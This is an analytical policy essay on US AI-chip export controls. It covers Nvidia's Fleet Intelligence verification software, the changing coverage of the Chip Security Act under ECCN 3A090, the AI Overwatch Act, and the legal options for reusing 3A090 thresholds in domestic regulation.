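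Checking GPUs with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence depends heavily on the chip's designer and the server's operator. As Nvidia describes it, the operator installs a small program on each GPU server. The program collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs them using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with reference values that the company created when it built the firmware. These checks run daily or on demand and can show that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. They don't show where the GPU is, which the tool estimates separately.

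The operator's program is read-only and free, and Nvidia publishes its source code. An integrator could install it before shipping a server but couldn't produce the certificates or reference values itself. Supermicro couldn't build an equivalent service for Nvidia chips without Nvidia's help.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool works with three generations of datacenter GPUs, but its signed checks work only with the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If a mandate required signed proof from every covered chip, the tool couldn't yet provide it for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, two of Nvidia's best-known products.

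The software was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to chips. On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to all non-US neoclouds so that they could verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or which generations it covers, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

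Whether this policy applies depends on the type of customer, rather than on what is inside the machine, as under 4A090. On its face, it doesn't apply to a Malaysian manufacturer that buys H200 servers for its own use, or to an American cloud company's datacenter in Frankfurt. An operator's software also can't report a server that was diverted before installation. To notice that such a server is missing, Nvidia would need to know which customer received each GPU, and when an integrator made the sale, the integrator is the original source of that information.

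Nvidia has some power over what happens after a sale. Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* relays a Financial Times report that the company blocked shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Huang argued in June that datacenters built with smuggled products wouldn't work without continuing support, according to The Next Web (2026). That claim seems too strong, since Engadget also mentions Bloomberg's evidence of restricted Blackwell GPUs in a Chinese datacenter. A small designer like Tarnwick would have much less influence over its integrators, and would probably need the law to require them to keep and share sales records.

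## Which chips would the Chip Security Act and similar bills cover?

The latest public version of the Chip Security Act, from June 2026, would apply to exported datacenter products that meet 3A090 or a related classification. Unlike the first version, it excludes gaming cards. It clearly includes AI servers that encrypt data, which the first version may have missed. It also covers "functionally equivalent" items, but vendors can't identify these from a datasheet.

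The final text could still differ. Congress plans to pass the act as part of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027, which negotiators had not released by December 4, 2026. The House passed its version of the defense bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed to begin debate on its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eastland's sources say the Chip Security Act changed little in later talks between the chambers, but they don't say which earlier version the negotiators started from. A year earlier, Nvidia led a successful effort to keep another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defense package.

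### How the wording changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House companion with seven cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A draft substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), followed in July. Huizenga then tried to add the act to last year's defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), and to this year's through his June 2026 amendment.

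The trigger is the same in every version: an export, a reexport, or a transfer within a foreign country. The other terms changed.

| Version | ECCNs listed | Wording for other products | Mechanisms accepted | Deadline | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, May 2025 | 3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090, 4A003.z | Products under a successor or "substantially similar" ECCN | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | 180 days | None |
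| Draft substitute, July 2025 | Same four | Same | Lists audits, company certifications and ping-based checks as examples | One year | Only after Commerce extends US jurisdiction to foreign chips and finds that insufficient; 7 days' notice to Congress |
| Draft House amendment, August 2025 | Same four | Same | Same as July | One year | Same as July |
| House amendment, June 2026 | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and "related .z" ECCNs | "Functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" | Similar list, but the mechanism only has to show whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern | One year | If the duty unduly burdens US competitiveness and conflicts with national security, and existing powers haven't solved the problem of foreign chips; 30 days' notice |

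The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version in March 2026. Its main duty, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), has the same trigger and one-year deadline as the June amendment. The committee's version requires verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June amendment requires it to the extent consistent with the Commerce Department's own recommendations to Congress. The amendment would therefore give the department more control over how much verification is required.

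If the president signed the June text in late December 2026, those recommendations would be due around July 2027, a proposed rule in September and a final rule in December. Commerce could later require stronger mechanisms, but the first might not take effect until the end of 2030. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that these periods are far too long given how quickly AI advances.

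### Testing the wording on particular products

The table applies the three main forms of the definition to products that are hard to classify, with an ordinary H100 for comparison.

| Product | May 2025 | July and August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 accelerator (3A090) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| AI server that encrypts data (5A002.z) | Unclear | Unclear | Covered |
| RTX 4090 gaming card (3A090) | Covered | Covered unless Commerce removes it, but no duty to require a mechanism | Excluded |
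| Gaming PC with an RTX 4090 (5A992.z) | Unclear | Unclear, but no duty to require a mechanism | Excluded |
| Loose stack of high-bandwidth memory (3A090.c) | Covered, read literally | Covered, read literally | Covered, read literally |
| H20 accelerator (outside 3A090) | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Unclear |

### Servers that encrypt data

Seven hardware .z paragraphs identify products in other ECCNs that meet the 3A090 or 4A090 parameters, and the introduced bill lists only two of them. A server classified under 5A002.z because it encrypts data is not on the list. Commerce could argue that 5A002.z is "substantially similar" to 4A090 because both depend on the same chip performance. An exporter could reply that 5A002 is an encryption entry and that Congress could have listed its .z paragraph but did not.

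This could have been a large gap, because modern servers routinely encrypt data. Suppose Tarnwick sells its Anvil accelerators inside the United States to an integrator, which builds them into servers that encrypt data and ships the servers to Malaysia. Tarnwick exports nothing, and the integrator exports only products under 5A002.z. If 5A002.z doesn't count as similar, neither company has a duty.

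The June amendment fixes this by naming 5A002.z and adding "related .z" ECCNs. It doesn't define "related", but the natural reading includes every .z paragraph that refers to the 3A090 or 4A090 parameters, so 5A992.z would qualify too. Two of those paragraphs control software, which has no physical location to verify. Commerce would presumably ignore them, since the definition concerns integrated circuits, computers and "other" products.

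### Gaming and workstation cards

The Chip Security Act as introduced didn't exclude gaming chips. It would have required location verification for every exported RTX 4090, which Nvidia designed for gamers, because the card meets 3A090.a.1. By contrast, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January that a related chip bill was "not about kids playing Halo on their televisions", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

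The July and August drafts let Commerce narrow the definition to products "marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". They also state that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require mechanisms for anything else. They mention only marketing, whereas Note 2 to 3A090 also covers what the vendor designed the chip for. A vendor could have designed a card for servers, advertised it only for workstations and avoided the duty.

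The June amendment covers products "designed or marketed" for datacenters and excludes other products outright. It also requires Commerce to keep adjusting the definition so that it covers only datacenter products.

Vendors would gain more from avoiding the datacenter label under the June amendment than under 3A090, where the label stops mattering at a TPP of 4,800. The amendment has no such ceiling, so a workstation card with a TPP of 20,000 would still meet 3A090, but its vendor would have no duty to secure it. For example, Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell comes in Server and Workstation Editions with the same TPP of about 8,000. The Server Edition is a datacenter product, but the Workstation Edition could qualify for the amendment's exclusion. Exporters could also ship any number of RTX 5090s without a security mechanism, although three of them have more combined TPP than an H100.

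The amendment applies the duty to a "covered integrated circuit product", but its exclusions modify "covered integrated circuit", a term it never defines. Someone could argue that the exclusions therefore have no effect. A court would probably apply them anyway, because the rest of the amendment shows that they were meant to apply.

Another inconsistency affects datacenter chips that aren't for AI. The definition refers to datacenter use in general, but under another clause, Commerce doesn't have to require mechanisms for products "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". An FPGA sold only for processing network traffic in datacenters could therefore meet the definition without Commerce having to require a mechanism for it.

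### Central processors and switches

The June amendment also excludes central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a computer's ordinary programs. Some CPUs now do AI arithmetic fast enough that 3A090 could cover them. Each core in recent Intel Xeon server processors can perform 2,048 operations on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle. A processor with 128 cores running at 2 gigahertz can therefore perform about 524 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 4,200. Whether 3A090 covers such a processor depends on its die area, but under the amendment Intel wouldn't need to secure it either way.

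The exclusion applies to microprocessors "that are not graphics processing units or similar products". AMD's MI300A, which combines CPU and GPU cores in one package, probably counts as similar to a GPU. Makers of less familiar designs, such as Groq's LPU and Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, could more easily argue that their chips are excluded. Both are processors but not GPUs, and whether they are "similar" depends on whether one compares purpose or architecture. Purpose is the better test, since the sponsors want to track AI accelerators and GPUs are only the best-known kind.

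Network switch chips are also exempt if their dominant function is routing traffic. This exemption addresses most of the concern about telecommunications equipment, but it wouldn't cover a router that also contained a separate AI accelerator.

### High-bandwidth memory

All versions refer to 3A090 without specifying a paragraph, so they cover paragraph c, on high-bandwidth memory, as well as the two paragraphs on processors. A memory stack shipped on its own is therefore a product "classified under" 3A090.

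None of the act's exclusions clearly removes memory, though the sponsors probably didn't have it in mind. A loose memory stack has no network connection, so it can't answer a message from a landmark server. The act is limited to products for AI datacenters, but memory makers advertise these stacks for that use. The exemption for companies that only fabricate chips doesn't cover Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, because they design the memory they make. And since the June amendment expressly excludes CPUs and network switches, a lawyer could argue that Congress would have excluded memory too if it had wanted to.

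There is a reasonable case for covering high-bandwidth memory, because Chinese companies need it for their own accelerators and diversion is a real concern. An auditor could count the stacks that enter a packaging plant and compare them with the accelerators that leave it. Under the June amendment, Commerce could limit the requirements for memory to audits, or perhaps use its recommendations to Congress to leave memory out.

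A drafter who wants to cover only processors could refer to products that "meet the parameters of 3A090.a or 3A090.b". That phrase would also cover chips with encryption without listing the .z paragraphs, but servers would still need separate wording.

### What "functionally equivalent" adds

To count as similar under the introduced bill, a product must be classified under an ECCN that resembles 3A090 or another ECCN on the bill's list. The H20 probably doesn't qualify, because BIS puts chips below the 3A090 thresholds in ECCNs with much lighter controls.

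Huizenga's June amendment applies the comparison to the items themselves, so a product could qualify regardless of its ECCN. This can plausibly be read in two ways.

On the narrow reading, the phrase covers products that perform like a covered chip but are excluded by a gap in the formula. Examples include a chip with only planar transistors and a TPP of 4,000, or one that does its arithmetic in analog circuits. A chip below the thresholds isn't equivalent, because the thresholds separate covered chips from all others.

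Under the broad reading, coverage depends on the work a chip can do. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP but can generate text faster for a single user, so Commerce could call it functionally equivalent for that task. This would make the act much harder to avoid, because reducing one specification and keeping the rest would no longer guarantee that a vendor's chip is exempt.

The broad reading would also make the duty hard to predict. Tenstorrent's Wormhole n300 card, which has two dies, meets 3A090.b, while the n150, which has one of the same dies, falls just outside. The two cards run the same kinds of programs, and the n150 has 56% of the n300's TPP. The amendment does not specify whether the n150 is close enough to be "substantially similar".

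Vendors normally classify their own products. Violating the June amendment would count as violating the Export Control Reform Act, which allows civil penalties without proof of intent. Nvidia can pay lawyers to assess every product and negotiate with Commerce. A startup might add a mechanism it doesn't need, or leave one out and hope that Commerce agrees. Its distributors would also struggle to tell which products are covered, because the ECCN on an invoice would no longer be enough to determine that.

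Commerce is unlikely to resolve many of these cases by testing products. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost about $12 million through 2031, or roughly $2 million a year. That money would also have to pay for writing the rules and preparing annual reports.

Courts seem more likely to uphold the narrow reading, because the broad one would leave the 3A090 thresholds with little purpose. Commerce could still use the phrase to cover the H20 if it named the chip in a public rule and gave the vendor time to comply. Congress could get most of the benefit by requiring such a notice before any duty applies to a product outside the listed ECCNs.

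### What happens when BIS changes 3A090

A change to 3A090 would probably change the act's coverage automatically. The act refers to products "classified under" the entry, and an exporter classifies a product under the rules in force when it ships. Courts sometimes read a reference to a specific law as meaning that law as it stood when Congress made the reference, but the 2025 versions of the act mention successor ECCNs, so their drafters expected the list to change.

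If BIS raised every threshold in 3A090 to a TPP of 21,000 because it no longer objected to exports of older chips, the entry would stop covering the H100 and H200. Under the 2025 versions of the act, their vendors would then no longer have to secure them, even in countries where smuggling remained a problem. If BIS instead added a memory bandwidth threshold that the H20 exceeded, the act would cover the H20 without another vote in Congress.

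The "successor" wording works well if BIS only renumbers the entry. How it would apply is less clear if BIS splits the entry in two, or abolishes it and relies on letters to individual companies. The June amendment drops the word "successor", but a chip that lost its old ECCN could still count as functionally equivalent to one that had been classified under that ECCN.

Commerce would therefore have a lot of control over a law that Congress wrote partly because it distrusts how the department handles chip exports. Drafters could limit that control by setting a minimum, for example by covering any datacenter chip that met the 3A090 thresholds on the date of enactment, plus anything BIS added later.

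### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act (H.R. 6875) is a sales restriction rather than a governance mandate. It would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern.

3A090 alone can't distinguish the H200, which the administration has allowed some Chinese companies to buy, from the Blackwell B200, because both meet paragraph a. A bill that treats them differently needs its own threshold between the H200's TPP of 15,832 and the B200's of about 36,000, or another measure that separates them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee added a "restricted" tier to the bill in January. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the tier would stop Blackwell sales, Roll Call reports.

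Accounts conflict on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version from November that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, while Eastland, writing a few days later, describes a block of at least 18 months. The text may have changed between the two reports, or "at least" may allow for an extension.

A fixed performance tier would work less well the longer it stayed in force. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's datacenter performance doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best chips would become about twice as fast during an 18-month ban. A tier set at Blackwell's level would still separate the newest chips from the H200 when the ban ended, but after ten years it might cover most chips on the market unless someone updated it.

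The two acts would often apply to the same chip in different places. Nvidia couldn't sell a B200 to a company in China, but it could sell one in Malaysia with a security mechanism. The Overwatch Act could also indirectly affect which chips the Chip Security Act covers. It would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If that role extended to the 3A090 thresholds, Commerce would find it harder to release a group of chips from both the export controls and the tracking duty.

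### Products the export trigger misses

The chip-tracking bill covers AI accelerators, so it is narrower than Senator Elizabeth Warren's description of its aim, "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Most chips that leave the country aren't AI accelerators. The bill also covers reexports, which include some shipments that never pass through the United States.

The rule would impose no duty on chips that stay in the United States, like Tarnwick's Vault, or on chips that are already abroad when it takes effect and stay with the same user. If a Malaysian cloud company bought H100s in 2025 and sells them to another Malaysian company in 2028, that sale is an in-country transfer, so the chips would then need a mechanism. The seller could use an audit, because the amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require location verification that involves physical changes to hardware. Smugglers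 who ignore the transfer rules would presumably ignore this requirement too.

Foreign chips are harder for the act to cover. It takes its definitions of "export" and "reexport" from the Export Control Reform Act, which uses those terms for items subject to US controls. If a Korean startup designs an accelerator, has Samsung make it in Korea and sells it to a datacenter in Saudi Arabia, the act covers the sale only if US rules on foreign-made products give the US government jurisdiction. Huawei's accelerators may fall under those rules, but Huawei is unlikely to install an American tracking mechanism.

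The same limit could affect American designers, because the rules on foreign-made products partly depend on the destination. Nvidia might have a duty for a server it ships from Texas to Germany but not for an identical one that a partner builds in Taiwan and ships to Germany. Congress could prevent this by applying the duty to any covered product that a US company designs, wherever it is made.

The waivers show that the drafters saw the problem with foreign competition. The July and August 2025 versions would let Commerce extend US jurisdiction to foreign chips, then waive the act's requirements if that failed. The June amendment relies on Commerce's existing powers and makes the waiver harder to use. But a waiver could lift "any requirements", which might free every vendor from the duty, not only those with foreign competitors.

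Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 Commerce had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. The June amendment covers these chips if they ship and meet 3A090, but a location check would place a chip in China whether Tencent still had it or had passed it to a military laboratory. Detecting such a transfer would require an audit or a check tied to a specific datacenter. The introduced bill was stronger on this point because it required license holders to report credible information that a chip had gone to a different user.

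### Which companies would have to act

The June amendment exempts foundries like TSMC from the mechanism requirements. Supporters and journalists often describe the duty as one on chipmakers, which is misleading for these foundries. For example, *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, refers to "advanced chip manufacturers".

The exemption doesn't extend to records. The bill as introduced would let Commerce demand information about a chip's location and user only from companies with an export license or other authorization. The June amendment would let it demand information from anyone who helps design, make, sell, distribute or export a covered product that is going abroad. Tarnwick would therefore have to provide the serial numbers of its Anvils if Commerce asked, even if it sold them all to an integrator in California.

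Commerce would still have to decide who must install and operate the mechanism. The June amendment requires it to ask the public which categories of companies the duty should apply to, so neither Tarnwick nor the integrator could be sure of its role until Commerce issued the final rule.

### Is the duty feasible for everyone it covers?

Eastland reports that Nvidia and other members of an industry group, presumably the Semiconductor Industry Association, said chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Rehman suspects that pressure from the association led Congress to lengthen the deadlines.

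In private, however, Nvidia reportedly told Representative Bill Foster, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor in the House, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. Newsroom America attributes this to a November report in MIT Technology Review. Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, but Nvidia later decided to make some overseas customers use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which supports the account.

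Other covered vendors may not be able to do what Nvidia can. The act would also apply to startups with no software for monitoring chips in customers' datacenters, to integrators that depend on other companies' firmware and, read literally, to memory makers whose products can't respond to a ping. The industry's objection was stronger against the bill as introduced, which gave every vendor 180 days to verify location and had no waiver.

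The later versions of the bill address much of this concern by accepting audits and attestations. Huizenga has described the bill as "scaling up best security practices", which fits audits and attestations better than it fits requiring new hardware. A startup that has sold 500 accelerators to three datacenters could probably pay someone to visit and count them. For a vendor with thousands of small customers, visits would cost much more per chip, and software would be the only practical choice.

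In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Mast argues for the bill on the grounds that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. That is a good reason to reject exemptions for small vendors whose chips are as capable as Nvidia's, but a weaker reason to impose the same mechanism on all of them. The June amendment lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by party.

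## Could the same definition trigger duties inside the United States?

Congress could use 3A090's thresholds in a domestic law, but that law would have to create the duty, because export-control law doesn't regulate the ordinary sale or use of a chip that stays in the country. Congress would also have to decide whether the law's definition changes each time BIS amends 3A090. BIS can amend it without first asking for public comments, and its reasons may have nothing to do with domestic safety.

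### Who would have the duty

Tarnwick sells the Vault only to an American cloud company for a datacenter in Ohio, so the Vault never triggers an export mandate. A domestic mandate could apply to it in three ways.

| Trigger | Who has the duty for the Vault | What the trigger misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sale in the United States | Tarnwick | Chips sold before the law, and chips a company designs for its own use |
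| Installation in a US datacenter | The cloud company or its contractor | Chips already in place |
| Operation in the United States | The cloud company | Chips in storage |

A duty that applies when chips are sold suits features built into the silicon, because the designer can add them before production. But Google has mainly installed its TPUs in its own datacenters and rented out time on them, so such a duty could miss one of the largest groups of AI chips in the United States.

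A duty on operating chips would cover Google's TPUs and chips that companies bought years ago. Their operators would need to comply through records, software or audits. Ansari rates monitoring based on cloud companies' billing and usage records as deployable now. He also notes that the H100 already has counters that track its operations. He considers them weak against a determined cheat, because they are meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware, but suitable for domestic regulation where providers cooperate.

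Gaming cards would be a bigger problem for a domestic duty than for an export duty. 3A090 covers the RTX 4090, so a duty on everyone who operates a 3A090 chip would apply to Americans who own that card. An export duty rarely affects them, since few people ship a gaming PC to another country.

A company that never exports may never have classified its chips. Tarnwick could easily calculate the Vault's TPP and performance density from its own design, but the cloud company might not know the die area. A duty on operators would work better if vendors had to give buyers these figures.

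Importers already have to check some products against technical thresholds for chips. Since January 2026, a US tariff has applied to chips within two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that importers in three customs categories for computers and parts must declare whether each product falls under the tariff. But the declaration doesn't establish whether a product meets 3A090, and unmounted chips normally enter under a different customs category.

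### Where the legal authority could come from

The Bureau of Industry and Security says its authority under the Export Control Reform Act covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The act also allows other actions necessary to carry it out, but that wording would hardly support legal duties for a sale from Texas to Ohio.

Export law applies to some conduct inside the United States. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export, and BIS can restrict Americans' support for certain foreign weapons programs and military intelligence services. Neither power covers an American company's ordinary use of a chip.

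The November 2026 rule on remote access applies more broadly abroad than it could in the United States. As the National Law Review explains, chips already installed in a foreign datacenter can need new authorization if the datacenter starts providing enough computing power to a Chinese company. BIS can require this because its regulations treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, which they don't do for the same change within the United States.

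The president has other powers, including those under the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in his 2023 executive order on AI to require reports from companies. That authority suits a reporting duty better than a requirement to redesign a chip.

The January 2026 tariff relies on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. According to the proclamation that imposed the tariff, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. A ban on importing AI chips without a governance feature could therefore affect much of the market.

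It is less clear that section 232 would allow such a ban. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld fees on oil imports under section 232 but warned that the section didn't authorize every action with a remote effect on imports. It also couldn't support a duty on chips made and assembled in the United States, and it probably couldn't make an operator keep a feature running for years. A new statute would be a much firmer legal basis.

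That statute would still have to respect the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest records on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. A law that gave officials unlimited access to datacenter records could fail for the same reason. O'Gara and colleagues warn that carelessly designed hardware mechanisms could increase government surveillance.

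### Three ways to borrow the definition

Congress could name 3A090 as it stood on a fixed date, name it "as amended from time to time", or copy its numbers into the statute.

Suppose a law passed in 2027 requires companies that operate 3A090 chips to report large training runs. The Vault has a TPP of 18,000, so the cloud company in Ohio has to report. In 2028, to make exports easier, BIS amends 3A090 to cover only chips with a TPP of at least 21,000.

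If the law refers to 3A090 as amended, the cloud company can stop reporting on the day BIS's change takes effect, even though it still has the same chips and trains the same models, and nobody responsible for domestic safety has decided that the reports are unnecessary. If the law instead refers to 3A090 as it stood on a fixed date, or copies its numbers into the statute, the company must keep reporting.

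The table adds two other changes that BIS might make.

| Change by BIS | 3A090 on a fixed date | 3A090 as amended | Copied numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the lowest TPP to 21,000 | Vault's duty continues | Vault's duty lapses | Vault's duty continues |
| Adds a memory bandwidth test that the H20 meets | H20 stays outside | H20 becomes covered | H20 stays outside |
| Moves AI chips to a new ECCN | No effect | Unclear unless the law includes successor entries | No effect |

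BIS has often eased exports without changing the definition. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China amended parts 742, 744 and 748 of the EAR but not part 774, which contains 3A090. A domestic duty tied to 3A090 would have survived that change, but one tied to BIS's licensing policy might not have.

The AI Diffusion Rule shows another drawback of referring to licensing rules. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but didn't formally rescind it until November 2026. For those 18 months, a domestic law covering chips "requiring a license worldwide" would have depended on a requirement that was still in the regulations but that BIS was not enforcing.

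Citing the export-control entry as of a fixed date and copying its numbers into the statute have similar effects, but copying lets Congress fix problems in the definition. Congress could leave out high-bandwidth memory, state whether an FPGA's look-up tables count, and add a rule for chips with only planar transistors. A fixed-date reference would adopt the whole entry, including its drafting errors, and companies would have to keep consulting a version that BIS had replaced.

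Anyone reusing the thresholds would also need to copy the rules on sparsity and bit length, because a TPP of 1,600 is ambiguous without them. The January tariff repeats those rules and the formula, along with the apparent misprint "annual or brochure".

Fixed numbers go out of date as chips get faster, so Congress could copy the numbers and let a domestic agency revise them after public comment. It could also require the agency to consider each BIS amendment within, for example, 180 days. This would keep the two definitions close without letting an export decision automatically end a safety duty.

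If the statute named 3A090 without specifying a version, a court would have to choose one. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a reference to a specific statute normally adopts that statute as it stood when the referring law was enacted, while a reference to a general body of law includes later changes. A reference to an ECCN seems specific, so a court might apply the definition as it stood at enactment even if Congress expected it to change.

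### Should a domestic duty follow rules made without prior comment?

A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments, and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security from these steps, and the bureau also relies on a separate exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. Because section 1762 excludes the bureau's decisions from the usual provisions on judicial review as well, a company that considered a new threshold arbitrary would have few ways to challenge it.

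BIS can therefore act quickly. It filed the remote-access rule for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Comments remain open until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS's February 2025 correction to 3A090 took effect three days before it appeared in the Federal Register.

BIS has good reason to impose export controls quickly, because foreign buyers could stockpile a chip if they knew months ahead that it would be restricted. That reason is much weaker for a chip that is already in the United States and will stay there. A domestic duty could also fall on organizations that export nothing. A university that runs a small cluster, for example, has little reason to keep track of BIS's rules and might not learn that a change had given it a new duty.

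Courts would probably let Congress adopt BIS's future changes to the definition. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court upheld a law that applies state criminal law on federal land, including state laws passed later. If Congress can adopt future decisions by state legislatures, it can probably adopt those of a federal agency.

An agency acting on its own has less freedom to link its regulations to a definition that may later change. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) used to charge hydroelectric companies for federal land according to a schedule kept by the Forest Service. When the Forest Service changed how it calculated the schedule, FERC applied the new rates without asking for comments. A federal appeals court set those rates aside in *City of Idaho Falls v. FERC* (2011). If Commerce linked a domestic regulation to 3A090 without clear instructions from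 Congress, a company could cite that case after BIS changed the thresholds.

Some states are stricter. In *Protz* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down a law that required doctors to assess injured workers using the "most recent" edition of a private medical guide, reasoning that the legislature had given away its lawmaking power. The export-control definition comes from a federal agency, not a private association, but a state that wanted to regulate chips would still be safer copying the numbers into its own law than referring to the current federal definition.

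### What earlier measures used

The Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act concern chips sold abroad, so they offer little guidance for a domestic duty. The January 2026 tariff, the 2023 executive order and the AI Diffusion Rule are more useful guides, although none of them required a governance feature on every chip in the United States.

**The tariff.** U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* gives the two ranges that result in a 25% duty. A chip, or a product containing one, must have either:

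- a TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500, with DRAM bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 GB/s
- a TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with DRAM bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 GB/s

The Nvidia H200 falls in the lower range and AMD's MI325X in the upper one. The H100's memory is too slow for the lower range, so this tariff doesn't apply to it. It doesn't apply to the more powerful B200 either.

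These ranges fit the tariff's purpose. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The chips have to be tested in the United States before they go to China, and importing them for the test triggers the tariff. Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) describes the tariff as a way for the government to take a cut of the sales.

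The tariff exempts most chips that stay in the country, including those for research, startups, repairs, public agencies and large datacenters. A datacenter qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, which is enough for roughly 70,000 H200s. White & Case point out that the instructions don't explain how importers should prove the intended use. A domestic mandate with exemptions based on use would have the same problem.

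The tariff also shows that two definitions drafted separately can cover different chips. Gibson Dunn (2026) concludes that the tariff and BIS's January rule on sales to China were meant to cover the same chips. But BIS's rule sets only upper limits, so a chip with a TPP of 18,000 could qualify for case-by-case review and not owe the tariff. A chip with a TPP of 21,050 could owe the tariff but be ineligible for that review, because it is just over BIS's limit.

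O'Gara and colleagues report that the 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster above a separate threshold to report its location and total computing power. Ansari gives that threshold as more than 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking.

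The order didn't specify a bit length for the cluster threshold. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,500 H100s with 8-bit numbers and about 101,000 with 16-bit numbers. A threshold in TPP would have avoided most of this ambiguity.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would make the reports regular and raise the networking figure to 300 gigabits per second. Because it was acting under the Defense Production Act, it asked for comments first. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

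Ansari argues that the order showed this kind of reporting is administratively feasible. That seems generous, because companies never had to follow a final rule, and he acknowledges that the accuracy of such reports is untested.

California's legislature copied the original cluster threshold into SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required cluster operators to check certain customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. If he had signed it, the state threshold would have remained in effect after the federal order ended, because the bill contained the numbers instead of referring to the order.

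In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports according to the total TPP of the chips sold to a buyer or country. A license exception for small orders allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP per year, and most countries had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. The rule could also have affected chips inside the United States. An American cloud company that wanted the broadest permission to build datacenters abroad would have had to keep at least half of its controlled computing power in the United States, so it would have had to count its domestic chips.

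The table converts these totals into H100s and adds the datacenter threshold from November 2026.

| Measure | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, plus fast networking | 50,500 to 101,000 |
| Diffusion rule, small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Diffusion rule, country allocation | 790 million TPP over three years | 49,900 |
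| November 2026 rule, foreign datacenters | 12 million TPP | 758 |

### Is 3A090 a good choice for domestic duties?

The best argument for reusing 3A090 is that it would save time. Nvidia, AMD and the large server makers already classify their products, and BIS has spent years answering questions about the entry. A new definition would need its own guidance and would probably be challenged in court. Using one definition for export controls and domestic duties would also let a vendor calculate TPP and performance density once, and might help if governments later use 3A090 as a starting point for international rules.

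The gap that let Nvidia sell the H20 in China may also matter less inside the United States, because an American company that trains models can buy H100s.

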